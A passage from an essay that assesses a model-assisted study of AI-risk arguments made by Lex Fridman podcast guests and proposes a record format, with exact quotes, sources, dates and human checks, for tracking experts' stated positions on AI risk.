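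The improvement is encouraging, but the number of arguments nearly doubled even though the guests had said nothing new, so a person's recorded position depends partly on which version of the software processed the interview. The students also worked from summaries written by models, so their check wouldn't have caught an important condition that a model had left out. GPT-4.1 did compare the summaries with the full transcripts, but it might miss the same errors as the other models. Human reviewers could test this by comparing a random sample of the final arguments with the recordings.

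The two versions can also differ on whether a guest stated a premise or left it implicit. In the first version, the models listed as implicit LeCun's premise that gradual progress leaves time to develop safety measures. The later version lists a closely related premise from the same interview as explicit, that gradual development lets engineers add safeguards step by step. The wording differs, so both labels may be defensible, but a reader can't tell without LeCun's own sentence.

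Andreessen's two premises in the table show a problem with the five types. Both are about what counts as good evidence, yet the models classed one as a definition and the other as a value. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about whether a method or estimate gives good grounds for belief. The share of clashes over "values" may therefore include some that aren't moral. That would strengthen the finding that the two sides are divided less by morals than by causes. But the totals also hide cruxes about evidence, which matter a lot in AI safety because a sceptic who won't accept a long theoretical argument as evidence is unlikely to be moved by another one.

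### Whether podcast guests stand for experts

Koçak and colleagues chose the Lex Fridman podcast because its guests are influential and have two or three hours to explain their views. They don't claim the guests are a random sample. In the first version, academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk, about 88% were men, and people who work in public policy were underrepresented. The guests also include the economist Paul Krugman and the investor Ray Dalio, whose expertise is mostly in subjects other than AI.

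A different guest list would probably produce a different balance of opinion, because guests from government and policy were significantly more likely than academics to draw pessimistic conclusions. The result about causes and values may be less sensitive to that balance, since optimists and pessimists used similar mixes of premises when they discussed the same topic. But that similarity doesn't correct for bias if the podcast rarely invites a whole group of critics. For example, more guests who study discrimination or labour rights might have raised more disputes about values.

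The interviews also date back to 2018, so the models can pair a remark made before ChatGPT with one made after it, and some of the disagreements may be between people who would agree today. The study is a good source of candidate cruxes, such as whether safeguards can keep up with gradual progress, but it can't show how many experts hold each position or what they think now.

### A record that people can correct

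An editor can avoid most of these errors by storing a little more information with each position. The sample below uses two of the attributions traced above:

| Field | Paul Christiano | Sam Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How likely is an AI takeover? | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? |
| Position | 22% | No probability in this source |
| Exact words | "Probability of an AI takeover: 22%" | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" |
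| Source | His post *My views on "doom"* | A Center for AI Safety statement that he signed |
| Date expressed | April 2023 | May 2023 |
| Stated or inferred | Stated | Any probability would be inferred |
| Definitions and conditions | Includes a later takeover by AI that other AI systems build; takeover is not the same as extinction | Compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war, without saying how likely it is |
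| Last checked | Date and name of the human checker | Date and name of the human checker |
| Person's response | Not yet asked | Not yet asked |
| Newer statements | None recorded | None recorded |

Recording an expert's exact words does the most to prevent mistakes. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, and the Longterm Wiki could add this check to its existing rules. A human still has to read the surrounding text, because an expert who gives a 50% chance of disaster "if nobody does anything about it" has not given an overall estimate of 50%. The human check matters just as much when a model drafts a whole document, as one did for the report on the Summit survey.

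Inferred positions can be useful, but an editor should store them separately from stated ones and never count the two together. Otherwise, a count of the experts on each side of a crux will include the model's guesses.

Experts should be able to correct their entries. An editor could email each expert their entry and ask whether they endorse it. Many won't reply, and the editor shouldn't treat that as approval, so the entry should record "no reply" with the date. Some experts may use corrections to make their past views look better, for example by lowering a forecast that proved too high. To prevent this, the editor can keep the original quotation and date and add the expert's response as a new entry, so that readers can see both.

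Even with models doing most of the reading, no editor will have time to confirm thousands of positions. The best ones to start with are those that could change a decision. For the funder with the 15% threshold, it is worth asking Christiano whether his current estimate is closer to 12% or 22%, while Yampolskiy's would be far above the threshold at either 90% or 99%.
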